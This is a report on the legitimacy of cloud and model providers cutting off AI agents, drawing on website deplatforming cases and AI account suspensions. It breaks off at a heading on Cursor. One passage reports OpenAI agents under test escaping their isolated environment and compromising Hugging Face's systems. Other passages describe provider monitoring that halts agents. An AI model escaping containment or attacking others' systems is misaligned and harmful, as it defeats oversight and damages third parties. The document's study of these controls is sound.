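# Who decides when an AI agent loses access to cloud computing or a model: legitimacy and accountability of infrastructure providers

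## Who can switch off an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as code, browsers and outside services. For example, an agent can find an overdue bill, write a reminder and send it, whereas a chatbot would only draft the reminder when asked. Operators, the people and organisations that run agents, rarely own everything the agents need. They rent computers, storage and networking from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud, and buy access to an AI model from a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Any of these companies can withdraw its service partly or fully, temporarily or permanently. They do so because of unpaid bills, suspected abuse or government orders, and sometimes by mistake.

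### One agent and its suppliers

In an invented example, a six-person bookkeeping practice has forty small businesses as clients. The clients upload invoices and receipts to the practice's website. An AI agent reads them, enters them in each client's ledger, prepares payments and emails the client when a receipt is missing.

This agent has two main parts. The model runs on the model provider's computers and produces only text. An ordinary program, which the practice wrote or bought, runs on a rented server and holds the passwords. When an invoice arrives, the program sends its text to the model through an API, the interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a provider's service. The model returns more text, which might be an instruction to enter £412 under supplies, and the program makes the entry. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law article on halting AI systems, treats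 this split as the point where an agent can be halted. A model asked to send an email only produces a request, and the program with access to the email account sends it. Conventional measures such as revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection therefore work on the program whatever the model produces. The practice can take these measures itself, but its suppliers can also take them without asking the practice.

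Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud providers have at least billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. That is probably enough to recognise the training of a very large model. Providers would need access to the customer's code and data to see more detail, so the bookkeeping program, which uses far less computing power, probably looks to them like any other small-business software.

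The cloud provider can see little of the agent, but closing the account stops much more than the agent. When Google Cloud suspends a project, it shuts down the project's workloads, locks users out and emails the owners. It also suspends any project whose sole owner it has suspended. The practice could lose access to its website, the forty sets of ledgers and any backups in the same account. According to AWS's *My account is suspended, and I want to regain access*, Amazon may delete resources on an account suspended for unpaid bills, closes the account if the customer does not reinstate it within 30 days, and deletes the remaining content 90 days after closure. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI agents that have escaped control, points out that an agent that calls a model through an API can run from a consumer laptop. The practice could therefore replace the server in an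 afternoon, but recovering the ledgers would be harder.

The model provider sees far more. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes the hosted API as the default way to deploy a capable agent and assumes that the provider logs each input and output with its time, session and account. The provider does not see the program, its tools or events in the outside world. It could read the practice's invoices and the model's instruction to pay one, but could not tell whether the payment had gone through unless the program reported this in a later request.

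Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a standard retention limit of 30 days for API traffic, with up to two years for material that the company's classifiers flag as breaking its usage policy and up to seven years for the associated safety scores. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models* policy, its newest models carry at least 30 days' retention and automated review by default, even when the customer buys them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A customer who buys a model this way therefore depends on both Anthropic and the reseller.

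When a provider cuts off access to a model, how much work stops depends on how narrowly the provider can target the cutoff. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can block further work in a single conversation when it finds a possible problem. OpenAI warns that a flag does not establish that the user broke a policy, and that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions. There is also no general way to resume the conversation. If an agent were stopped while making a business's twenty payments for the day, eleven might already have gone out, and someone would have to work out which.

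OpenAI can also block a single end user if the operator attaches an identifier to each user's requests. Suppose one of the forty clients sells laboratory chemicals, and its invoices keep triggering the classifiers that look for dangerous chemistry. OpenAI's *Safety checks* states that repeated high-risk requests lead to an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model, and the other thirty-nine clients lose their bookkeeping agent. If the operator supplies identifiers, OpenAI can block the chemical supplier alone, though it currently cannot unblock an individual identifier. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* makes the same distinction between one user and a whole organisation for models with strong hacking abilities, and notes that legitimate security work may occasionally trigger the checks. Anthropic's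 documented enforcement applies to organisations. The company can throttle, suspend or terminate a customer's access, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on AI models in use.

A provider can also change or withdraw a model when nobody has accused the customer of anything. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) lists choices that stay with the provider, including which version of a model a name points to, how many requests a customer may send, and when to retire a model.

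Because clients reach the practice through its web address, two more companies are involved. A domain registrar supplies the name. It knows who registered the name and can see the public website, but not the ledgers. If it suspends the name, the upload page and every email address that ends in that name stop working. *Internet Infrastructure and Content Moderation in the Shadows* (Laketić, 2025) reports that companies in the domain-name system increasingly receive demands to moderate what users publish. The second company is a network-security firm, which filters the traffic between the clients and the website. If the firm withdraws its service, the site can keep running, but it loses its protection against denial-of-service attacks, which a bookkeeper might not face for years. The ADL, an American group that monitors extremism, explains that in these attacks a flood of fake traffic overwhelms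 a site until it cannot answer real users.

Any service the agent logs in to, such as the accounting software, the bank or the tax portal, can also refuse its password, which locks out any staff who share the login. This may have little effect on the agent, since, as Perez observes, a program that loses one tool may retry, use another or take a different route. The services' operators can see exactly what the agent does on their own systems but, according to Chocron and colleagues, not which model provider's account it uses.

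An incident in July 2026 illustrates this division of knowledge. OpenAI agents under test broke out of their isolated environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, by Perez's account.

### Closing an account and removing a post

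Debates about what internet companies may take down have mostly concerned social media posts. The clearest case for treating the withdrawal of infrastructure differently comes from Protect the Stack's *Why Infrastructure Providers Should Not Police Content*, a statement signed by the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and dozens of other groups. It first argues that infrastructure providers cannot act as precisely as social media platforms. Twitter can block one tweet, but AWS can deny service only to a whole site or account, so lawful content is lost too. The groups cite copyright disputes in which registrars and hosting companies shut down entire sites over a single document.

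Their second argument is about notice. A platform can leave a note where a post used to be, but a host usually has no relationship with the people who visit its customers' sites and no practical way to tell them anything. A visitor who finds a dead link therefore cannot know whether the owner or someone else closed the site. Users are in effect bound by the terms of every company between them and the service they wanted, including companies they have never heard of.

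On 19 May 2026, for example, Google's automated systems suspended the production account of Railway, a company that hosts other people's applications and ran part of its own system on Google Cloud. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) describes the suspension as part of a wider automated action against several accounts, with no advance notice to individual customers. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), of Railway's engineering team, say that Google suspended the account incorrectly. The platform, which has 3 million users, was down for about eight hours. Even applications on computers outside Google's cloud failed, because part of Railway's network system was in the suspended account and the stored routes to those computers expired. The engineers took responsibility for a design that let one supplier's action bring down the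 whole platform. That is fair, but Railway's users had signed up with Railway and had no say in Google's decision.

An earlier fault at this level had also affected people with no cloud contract. In April 2024, a Google Cloud outage left members of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, unable to log in to their accounts; the fund has 615,000 members, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024).

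Whether the customer can go elsewhere also matters. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that when lower-level providers refuse service, they affect entire platforms rather than particular users, and that a few of these services have hardly any substitutes. For this reason, EFF (2022) places infrastructure on a spectrum, with submarine cables and internet exchange points at the end where no meaningful alternative exists. There are also few model providers, so some of them could be chokepoints.

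The contrast with removing a post is weaker for model providers than for hosts, though. The Protect the Stack statement is advocacy about online speech, and its argument about bluntness assumes that a company cannot pick out the offending item. A model provider can see the text. OpenAI can stop one conversation or one user, at least where the operator has set up the identifiers, which is closer to blocking a tweet than to dropping a website. But interrupting an agent leaves work half done. If a provider wrongly cuts off the bookkeeping agent and restores it a week later, some of the forty clients may have missed a payroll or a tax deadline, whereas the author of a post wrongly removed for a week loses a week of readers.

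### Legitimacy, accountability and due process

Whether a cut-off was justified depends on legitimacy, accountability and due process as well as the facts. A decision-maker has legitimacy when the people affected have good reason to accept its right to decide, which it may lack even when its facts are correct. Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to someone who can review it and impose consequences. A provider's support desk may explain a suspension and even reverse it, but it cannot penalise its own employer, so it does not make the provider accountable. Due process is fair procedure before a loss or soon after it, and consists of notice, reasons, a chance to answer and an impartial review. For agents, the procedure sometimes has to come afterwards, because nobody should have to hold a hearing before stopping a malfunctioning agent that is emptying a bank account.

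An employee of the model provider might look through a flagged batch of the practice's invoices, decide that they are fake and close the account the same afternoon, with no warning and nobody to appeal to. Even if the employee is right, and the closure stops the practice from inventing invoices to claim tax refunds, it is still illegitimate, because the employee could have done the same to an honest practice, which would have had no way of showing the mistake.

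In a different version of this case, the provider has a published rule against forged documents. It pauses the payments, sends the practice the suspect invoices, waits for an answer and gives the file to a reviewer who had no part in raising the alarm. The reviewer finds the answer unconvincing and closes the account. Months later, it turns out that a client had forged the invoices without the practice's knowledge. The decision was wrong, but the practice had good reason to accept how the provider reached it, and the file now contains what the practice needs to get the account back.

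Some executives have drawn the same distinction about themselves. After the network-security company Cloudflare dropped the neo-Nazi website Daily Stormer in 2017, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, insisted that such unilateral moves must never happen again and that such decisions must follow due process (Mitchell, 2019). Prince could hold that view and still think just as badly of the website.

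### Power without a public mandate

Providers usually justify cutting off a customer by pointing to their contract, since the customer accepted terms that allow suspension. This justification has some force for the bookkeeping practice, even if the practice had no chance to negotiate. It doesn't work for the forty clients, because they never agreed to the terms. A contract between two companies also doesn't settle how far either of them should act as a regulator of what AI agents may do.

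Public rules have not settled who can switch off an AI agent. Carnegie Endowment's *Cloud Access Restrictions and Content Moderation* found no robust public debate or consensus on when cloud providers should restrict access, and that the public knows little about how they decide. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none in force covers the servers that run an agent's program. Heim and colleagues propose that governments give compute providers formal duties, including enforcement.

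The missing mandate may also mean that AI systems are stopped too rarely. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible and the harm was informational or economic, as with deepfakes and fraud, people had some practical means of intervening but mostly lacked clear authority to act. Incident reports are an uneven sample, so the percentage is weak evidence about AI systems in general. Still, it is a reason not to treat every cut-off as an abuse of power.

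Cloud and model providers have the practical power to stop AI agents, but no public mandate to use it. This raises the questions of who should decide when an agent loses access to its computers or model, what procedure they should follow, and who should be accountable for mistakes. Hosting and network-security companies faced the same problem years earlier when they cut off websites.

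## What happened when infrastructure companies cut off websites?

In the best-known cases, Amazon and Cloudflare together dropped five websites between 2010 and 2022. Each time, the company acted during a public outcry and without a court order.

### Amazon and WikiLeaks

WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, began releasing American diplomatic cables on Sunday 28 November 2010. Attackers were flooding its Swedish host with traffic, and WikiLeaks was running the site on servers rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). On Tuesday, staff of the Senate's homeland security committee, chaired by Joe Lieberman, called Amazon to ask about its relationship with WikiLeaks, according to Associated Press (2010). Amazon removed the site the next morning, the internet-services company Netcraft reported. Visitors could not reach it for some hours, until WikiLeaks redirected them to hosts in Sweden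 and France.

Amazon gave its reasons a day later. *Amazon says it dumped WikiLeaks because it put innocent people in jeopardy* (Hennigan, 2010) quotes the company's statement that nobody could have redacted 250,000 classified documents carefully enough to protect the people in them. Amazon's terms required customers to control the rights to their content and not to injure anyone with it. The company denied that government inquiries had prompted the decision. But Amazon had hosted WikiLeaks since October, when the organisation published leaked military logs from Iraq, so the supposed breach was not new. Lieberman said the decision should set the standard for WikiLeaks' other suppliers, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Amazon boots WikiLeaks from its computers* (2010).

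Roberts (2010), in *Amazon's Wikileaks Takedown*, argued that if Amazon was telling the truth, its process was worse than giving in to a senator, who at least answers to voters. Only a couple of dozen organisations in the world could withstand the largest attacks, so a site under such an attack needed one of them and stayed online only as long as that company interpreted its own terms in the site's favour. Roberts accepted that WikiLeaks had no right to Amazon's servers in particular, but he thought Amazon should have followed some reasonable procedure, even one it had written itself.

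Payment companies were harder to replace than a host. The Cato Institute recounts that Visa, MasterCard, PayPal and others blocked donations to WikiLeaks. DW reported that a PayPal executive said his company had acted on a State Department letter calling the publication illegal. The letter was addressed to WikiLeaks and was not a court order. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler saw this as a general method, in which a suggestion of illegality creates public pressure on suppliers, who then do more than any court would have ordered.

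### The Daily Stormer and 8chan

In August 2017 the neo-Nazi website Daily Stormer published an article demeaning Heather Heyer, whom a driver had killed days earlier at a protest against white supremacists in Charlottesville, Virginia. GoDaddy, one of its suppliers, gave the site 24 hours to find another provider, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Cloudflare Removes Neo-Nazi Site From DDoS Mitigation Service*. Cloudflare, which protected the site against denial-of-service attacks, dropped it on 16 August and announced the decision afterwards.

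In *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*, Prince named no rule that the site had broken. Cloudflare's terms let it drop any user at its sole discretion, and the tipping point was the site's claim that Cloudflare secretly supported its ideology. Prince was blunter in an email to staff, quoted in ITPro's *Cloudflare terminates service to Daily Stormer*, where he wrote that he had woken up "in a bad mood" and decided that someone shouldn't be allowed on the internet.

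Prince also explained why he thought the decision was dangerous. He told Business Insider's *Cloudflare CEO* that hackers had been asking Cloudflare to stop protecting the site so that they could knock it offline, and that they did so as soon as the protection ended. Cloudflare had in effect let the attackers decide whether the site stayed up. Prince thought that legislators, courts and the police had the political legitimacy to restrict content, and that companies did not. He also thought due process required, at a minimum, that people can know the rules in advance and that decisions are public and not arbitrary. His own decision failed this standard, and in a newspaper article days later he worried that Cloudflare had not met it and perhaps never could. Konstantinos Komaitis of the Internet Society, a non-profit group, quotes the passage in Techdirt's *The Slope Gets More Slippery As You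 Expect Content Moderation To Happen*.

The decision also weakened Cloudflare's claim, made in its transparency reports since 2013, that it had never dropped a customer because of political pressure. Prince expected it to be harder to refuse governments from then on. Cloudflare later added an asterisk to the claim, as Techdirt noticed.

Two years later, on 3 August 2019, a gunman killed 23 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, apparently after posting a manifesto on 8chan, a largely unmoderated forum. Two other mass shooters had posted manifestos there that year. *Is A Tech Company Ever Neutral?* (Ruddock and Glaser, 2022) reports that Cloudflare first said it would keep 8chan as a customer, then reversed that decision within hours amid public outrage. Cloudflare notified 8chan on the day of the cut-off, which took effect at midnight Pacific time.

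Cloudflare came closer to stating a rule when it cut off 8chan. In *Terminating Service for 8Chan*, Prince drew the line at platforms that are "lawless by design" and have directly inspired tragic events, though he conceded that 8chan might not have broken the letter of the law. He wrote that Cloudflare was not a government, and that commercial success gave it no political legitimacy to judge content. He also doubted that the cut-off would achieve much. The Daily Stormer had quickly come back through a competitor that advertised its refusal to respond to legal process, and the site now boasted of having more readers than ever. 8chan went offline and later returned as 8kun.

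### Parler in court

Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, ran on AWS. On 9 January 2021, three days after the riot at the US Capitol, AWS emailed Parler that it would suspend all services at 11:59 p.m. the next day. AWS said Parler had no effective way of removing posts that incited violence. Parler went offline overnight and sued in the morning. This is the only one of the five cut-offs in which a judge examined the contract.

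The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) describes the contract dispute between Parler and AWS. Parler relied on clause 7.2(b)(i), which let either party end the agreement if the other committed a material breach and failed to repair it within 30 days of notice. Parler said it had received only hours. Judge Barbara Rothstein pointed to the next clause, 7.2(b)(ii), which let AWS terminate immediately upon notice whenever it had the right to suspend. Section 6 gave AWS that right if it determined that the customer was in breach. Clause 4.2 made Parler responsible for keeping its users' posts within AWS's acceptable use policy, which banned content that was abusive or "otherwise objectionable". The 30-day period therefore gave customers very little protection, because any breach that triggered it also allowed AWS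 to skip it.

AWS said that in the preceding weeks it had repeatedly told Parler about posts that encouraged violence, and that Parler had responded too slowly. It gave the court examples, which Rothstein declined to "dignify or amplify" by quoting. Parler said AWS had seemed content with its moderation efforts and had even appeared to want more of its business. But Parler did not deny that the posts broke the policy. It admitted to a backlog of some 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence, which it blamed on a surge of new users.

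On 21 January Rothstein refused a preliminary injunction that would have made AWS restore the service during the case. To get one, Parler had to show that it was likely to win, that it would otherwise probably suffer irreparable harm, and that both the balance of hardship and the public interest favoured it. Rothstein thought it unlikely to win on any of its claims. The contract claim failed because of the clauses above. Parler also alleged that AWS had conspired with Twitter to suppress a competitor, but it had no evidence of any agreement, and AWS did not yet host Twitter's feed. For its third claim, that AWS had wrongfully interfered with its business, Parler needed to prove an improper purpose or means. Parler said that it faced extinction, but it had conceded that money could compensate for much of the damage. Rothstein also rejected the idea that the public interest required AWS to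 host incendiary speech so soon after the riot.

The order was provisional. Neither side had yet obtained documents from the other, and Rothstein did not dismiss the claims. Parler made no free-speech argument, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. The ruling shows that AWS's contract probably allowed it to cut Parler off. Nobody had asked the court whether about a day and a half was fair notice for a service with 15 million accounts.

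Six other hosts then reportedly refused Parler, and it came back at first only as a blog, with help from the registrar Epik and a Russian company, DDoS-Guard. It soon went offline again because the regional registry for Latin America revoked the internet addresses that DDoS-Guard was using for it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can a Controversial User Really Get Kicked off the Internet?* recounts this episode, which received little attention at the time. Parler eventually returned.

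### Kiwi Farms

In August 2022 Clara Sorrenti, a transgender streamer in Canada, began campaigning for Cloudflare to drop Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users organised harassment, much of it against transgender people. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cloudflare, Kiwi Farms, and the challenges of deplatforming* (2022) reports her account that someone had sent local councillors a threatening email under her former name, and that the police had searched her flat and held her for eleven hours.

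Cloudflare refused at first. On 31 August Prince and Starzak, in *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, compared its security services to a fire department, which puts out fires in the homes of bad people too, and to a telephone company, which doesn't cut off racists. They repeated that Cloudflare lacked the political legitimacy to decide what stays online. They also reported that each earlier cut-off had led authoritarian governments to make many more requests for Cloudflare to drop human rights organisations, often quoting the company's own justification. Ruddock and Glaser could not tell whether Cloudflare's transparency reports included any of these requests, so the claim rests on Cloudflare's word.

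Three days later Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms. In Cloudflare's *Blocking Kiwifarms* (2022), Prince wrote that threats on the site had escalated over 48 hours into an emergency that put human life in immediate danger. Cloudflare had spent two weeks alerting the police in several jurisdictions, but the danger was growing faster than they could investigate. Prince kept his earlier doubts, writing that Cloudflare could properly have waited for legal process with the Daily Stormer and 8chan. Cloudflare made the Kiwi Farms decision alone because infrastructure companies had no way to work quickly with legal authorities when lives were at risk, which Prince said they needed.

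This exception fits Prince's principle reasonably well, because leaving a decision to the courts makes sense only if they can act in time. But outsiders couldn't check whether the exception applied, because, as Carpenter (2022) pointed out in *Cloudflare didn't want cybersecurity companies silencing speech*, Prince gave neither the number nor the nature of the threats. The forum apparently learned little more. The blog Initial Charge (2022) reproduces a complaint, seemingly from the forum's operator, that the suspension notice was vague and that there was no discussion. The blog also asked whether Cloudflare would lift the block if Kiwi Farms removed the illegal content, which Prince had not addressed.

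Kiwi Farms was back online shortly afterwards. It had installed a free bot-detection tool, and its visitors put up with slightly slower pages and an occasional test to prove they were human.

### The argument over neutrality

Parler's removal divided people who usually agree about online speech. EFF argued in January 2021 that companies low in the stack, those furthest beneath the websites people visit, should refuse to act as chokepoints at all. It expected the next cases to look less like Parler's and more like one from a few months earlier, when the video-call company Zoom blocked a San Francisco State University panel over one speaker's alleged links to a terrorist organisation. In its view, pressure that works against a notorious site will also work against people with far fewer resources.

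Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt set out to argue that dropping Parler was a mistake and found that he couldn't. In *A Few More Thoughts On The Total Deplatforming Of Parler*, he explains that AWS had only 32 per cent of the market, so Parler could look elsewhere, and if no other host wanted it, that was Parler's own doing. He would have worried much more about government pressure or a real lack of alternatives. The WikiLeaks case had troubled him for this reason, though he blamed Lieberman more than Amazon.

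Masnick's argument works as a defence of AWS, but it is weaker when every supplier refuses a customer, because a site refused by six suppliers is just as offline as one refused by a monopolist. Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, regarded people's freedom to use another service if they disliked Twitter's rules as the check on Twitter's power. He didn't think the infrastructure companies had coordinated, but their separate decisions still weakened that check.

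The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy argues that the law should prevent "viewpoint foreclosure," the end point of this process, at which a speaker is shut out of the internet entirely. A user banned by the large platforms can start a website, and if the host drops it, the user can buy servers. But nobody can build a private replacement for the internet's system of names and addresses, so a speaker who loses those has no alternative. Parler came closest to this when it lost its addresses. Total exclusion is technically possible, but it did not happen in these cases, since both Parler and the Daily Stormer got back online.

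EFF changed its mind about Cloudflare because Kiwi Farms came back online. It had criticised the block as an intervention by an infrastructure company, but withdrew that description in late 2022. EFF reasoned that a service isn't essential infrastructure if a site can replace it with a free tool, and that the owner of such a service shouldn't compare itself to a public utility. EFF could then applaud Cloudflare for dropping Kiwi Farms and still want essential infrastructure to stay neutral. It added that whether a service is essential can change with time and with the resources of whoever loses it. That qualification matters because the Daily Stormer went down at once in 2017 without the same protection.

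Other critics rejected neutrality altogether. Ruddock and Glaser argued that continuing to serve a site is as much a choice as dropping it. Cloudflare's analogy compared a site that lost protection to a burning house, but largely left out the people whom Kiwi Farms users harassed. Unlike a fire department, Cloudflare answers to its clients and shareholders rather than to the public. They also rejected the idea that the company could leave the matter to the police and courts, which have a poor record of protecting the people these forums target. The journalist Casey Newton, quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, had some sympathy with Prince's reasoning but noted that it conveniently spared Cloudflare difficult decisions.

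The dispute continued in 2026, when the ADL's *Keeping the Lights On* reported that Cloudflare still served WatchPeopleDie, a forum for videos of real killings. The ADL ties the forum's users to six attacks with 12 deaths in about two years. This does not show that cutting off the forum would have prevented any of the attacks, because it may have attracted violent people without making them more violent. The ADL's evidence about Cloudflare's procedures is more telling. Cloudflare took action against a white supremacist publisher after the ADL reported it, but then restored the service. Most of the complaints Cloudflare receives are about its "pass-through" services, where another company hosts the site, yet its transparency reports leave out most of the pass-through complaints that come from private parties.

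### From websites to agents

The Parler ruling is the most direct warning for operators. A bookkeeping practice whose cloud contract gives it 30 days to fix a breach should also check whether the next clause may let the provider cut it off sooner. The WikiLeaks case suggests that a government may be able to get a customer removed without an order, and Prince's experience suggests that a provider that gives way once will get removal requests from more governments.

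All five sites came back, and how quickly depended largely on what they had lost. Kiwi Farms found a free replacement for its traffic filter, but Parler had a much harder time finding a new host while the whole industry was watching. An operator who loses access to a model may be closer to Parler's position if the few other model providers also refuse it. The five sites also had unusually stubborn owners and loyal audiences, so an ordinary business might not survive an outage like the Daily Stormer's.

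The free-speech argument applies less well to AI agents. Most of the debate was about lawful but repellent publications, and it is often tolerable to wait for a court to rule on those. A malfunctioning agent can do more damage every minute, so the emergency that Prince treated as a rare exception could be fairly common. But a model provider that can stop a single conversation has less excuse for closing an entire account than AWS had with Parler.

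The public also knows an unusual amount about these decisions, because the websites were notorious. Prince wrote long posts explaining his decisions, reporters obtained his emails, and a judge published 14 pages on AWS's contract. Yet Cloudflare was receiving thousands of demands a day to drop customers, and most of its responses never made the news. If a model provider closed a six-person bookkeeping practice's account, the support desk probably wouldn't explain why.

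## Why have AI companies cut off their own customers?

Model providers have cut off customers, or threatened to, for suspected abuse, for using a subscription with software the provider doesn't allow, and for having a new owner. They also exclude customers because of their location. Most of what outsiders know about these cases comes from the providers' short notices and the customers' complaints. Rightly banned customers may complain too, so the best evidence of a mistake is the provider's own admission, which exists in only some cases.

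### Mistaken abuse detection

On 17 April 2026, Anthropic cut off Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, from its Claude models without warning, and more than 60 people lost their accounts. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* quotes Anthropic's email, which said that automated systems had found many signs of usage policy violations and that staff had then reviewed them. Anthropic did not tell Belo which rule it had broken or how. To appeal, Belo had to fill out a Google Form. Pato Molina, Belo's chief technology officer, complained in a widely shared post on X. Anthropic restored access after 15 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026).

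Molina later reported that the suspension was apparently a false positive. If so, the human check that Anthropic described failed to catch it. A reviewer who sees only the flagged signals, and nothing from the customer, can easily repeat the software's mistake. It's also unclear whether the appeal form helped, because Tom's Hardware could not tell whether Anthropic had reversed the decision on its own initiative or because of the bad publicity. A customer with fewer followers might have waited much longer.

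Belo's staff temporarily lost their conversation histories and the integrations that connected Claude to their other tools. Molina advised other companies never to rely on a single provider. A second provider would have let Belo's staff keep working, but they would still have lost access to what they had stored with the first. NDTV notes that many companies settle on one provider because using several requires more training and scatters their histories.

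An agricultural technology company seems to have had a similar experience soon afterwards, though the story is unconfirmed. In alpinisme's post *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an employee says that about 70 colleagues received emails one Monday suspending their Claude accounts. Anthropic invited each person to appeal individually, so the employee first assumed that the ban was individual too. The staff realised that Anthropic had suspended the whole organisation only when they compared notes. They wondered whether conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites had been flagged. A day and a half later, nobody had answered their appeal.

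The company also had a separate API account whose keys still worked, so any agent using them could have kept running. But the administrators could no longer see the account's usage or bills because Anthropic had banned their email addresses. If this report is accurate, the cut-off made little sense as a safety measure, because it stopped people from chatting with Claude but left automated access open and harder for the company to supervise. alpinisme also objected to banning an organisation for what one person may have done, because everyone could then lose access over the actions of a disgruntled employee or a careless intern.

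Anthropic now describes a somewhat better process in its help pages. Users whose organisation is on hold are told when they log in and can request a review there. Banned users can delete their accounts and export their data, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. API customers may get warnings, depending on the amount of violating traffic across their whole account. Anthropic also warns that replies to appeals are taking longer than usual.

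On 5 June 2026 OpenAI users began losing access to their accounts and to Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI acknowledged on its status page that it had "incorrectly suspended" some accounts, but did not say why or how many. The mistake was hard to undo. According to the log in Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), OpenAI began investigating at 13:26 UTC and announced at 16:09 that everything had recovered, but five hours later it was still finding more affected users. It emailed the users it had identified and closed the incident the next morning, after nearly 17 hours.

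Users whom OpenAI had not identified were worse off. A computer science student wrote in *Account Suspension Appeal*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that OpenAI had banned their account at 17:53 UTC the same day and had not answered several days of appeals. The ban came almost two hours after OpenAI first declared the problem solved. Either the error had lasted longer than OpenAI thought or the ban was a separate decision, and the student could not find out which.

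Four days later, according to *ChatGPT Pro Account Deactivated Overnight While Codex Was Running* (2026), OpenAI closed a subscriber's account while Codex was working overnight on trading software. OpenAI emailed the subscriber but did not specify what they had done wrong. The project included simulated trading and connections to exchanges. If an agent had been trading with real money, a cut-off at five in the morning could have left its positions open with nobody watching. It is unknown whether OpenAI was right to close the account.

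More complaints followed in late June. In *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*, a subscriber of three years described getting only automated replies that upheld the original decision. In *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, OpenAI restored another user's account and apologized for having "incorrectly deactivated" it, but the paid subscription was gone. This user suspected a fault in OpenAI's fraud detection. OpenAI acknowledged in one notice that its abuse and fraud systems had wrongly limited how much some accounts could use Codex, and its *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) records another error on 25 and 26 June. Neither notice mentions closed accounts, so a connection to these complaints is only a guess.

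EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) describes unverified reports of another wave of account closures on 7 November, in which some users lost access to their saved chats. Such reports can't establish how common mistakes are without totals for bans and successful appeals. But the June cases suggest that a wrongly banned customer is better off when the same fault has affected many others, because the provider then has a reason to look for it. A customer who was misjudged individually has to persuade the provider to reopen the case, often without knowing the accusation.

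### The case for speed and secrecy

Providers have good reasons to act before they are certain. If a thief is using a company's stolen API key to write malware, giving the company a week's notice before cutting off access lets the thief continue for that week. Fraud can also use up computing capacity that other customers have paid for. In August 2026 the head of OpenAI's Codex team said that users with unusual usage limits had mostly been converting subscriptions into API traffic and sharing it, according to DoNews' *OpenAI回应Codex限额异常* (2026). OpenAI's fraud controls had flagged them. If a provider had to settle a dispute with each reseller before acting, it couldn't keep up with them.

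A similar argument supports withholding details. Suppose a provider flags accounts that send requests from more than a certain number of places in an hour. If it explains this rule to everyone it suspends, fraudsters will stay just under the limit. It can't explain the rule only to honest customers, because it doesn't yet know which ones are honest.

Providers sometimes go further than these arguments justify. The need for speed can justify pausing an account before hearing from the customer, but not leaving an appeal unanswered for days once the account is closed and the danger has passed. A provider can also name the rule it suspects a customer of breaking without revealing its detection methods. Anthropic, for example, could have told Belo that it suspected fraud, malware, or stolen credentials. A fraudster already knows what the fraud was, so withholding the accusation mainly hurts customers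 who have done nothing wrong.

### Using a subscription through an outside agent

Google has suspended customers because of the program they used to access a model. Its coding tool, Antigravity, gives subscribers access to several models, including some of Anthropic's. Some subscribers connected their Google accounts to outside agent programs, such as OpenClaw and OpenCode, to let these agents use the subscription. Providers have a commercial reason to object, because subscribers pay the same monthly fee however much they use, and an agent can send requests all night. API customers, by contrast, pay for what they use.

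Google told Leonardo_Lopez only that it had disabled the service for a violation of its terms and that an appeal was possible, according to the notice the user posted in *Antigravity ban* on Google's developer forum. The user had been trying to reach a Claude model, so Google's decision also cut off access to Anthropic's product. Someone replied with a passage from the terms that forbids using outside software to access the service and gives OpenClaw as an example. Another user had appealed five days earlier and heard nothing, and had since moved to another provider and was coding there without trouble.

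Dozens of customers seem to have had similar problems. In another thread on the forum, *$250/mo Ultra Subscriber Banned Without Warning*, a subscriber reported that Google had disabled the service without warning, kept charging for it, and sent customers back and forth between two support departments. The subscriber had also read that one company lost half its accounts in a day. Another user, who thought connecting an outside program was harmless because it used the same allowance, lost access to Google's research tool as well.

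Two people in the thread defended Google. One thought the terms made it very clear that subscriptions were for Google's own tools and that anyone who wanted to use something else should buy API access. The other thought Google had needed to act promptly to protect its infrastructure and share capacity fairly. Users also disagreed somewhat about whether Google had given notice. A third user remembered a warning, but thought it was a poor one that should have appeared inside Antigravity.

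Google was entitled to enforce a price difference, and customers who ignored a clear term can't call the enforcement a mistake. But it's hard to see why Google needed to suspend their accounts. If it could tell that a request came from OpenClaw, it could have refused that request with a message explaining how to buy API access, and let the customer keep using Antigravity. The suspensions also look more like a business decision than a safety measure because OpenAI allowed the same kind of use. DoNews reports that in August OpenAI confirmed that subscribers could sign in through outside programs, including OpenCode, and objected only to reselling or mass distribution.

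### Cursor's new owner

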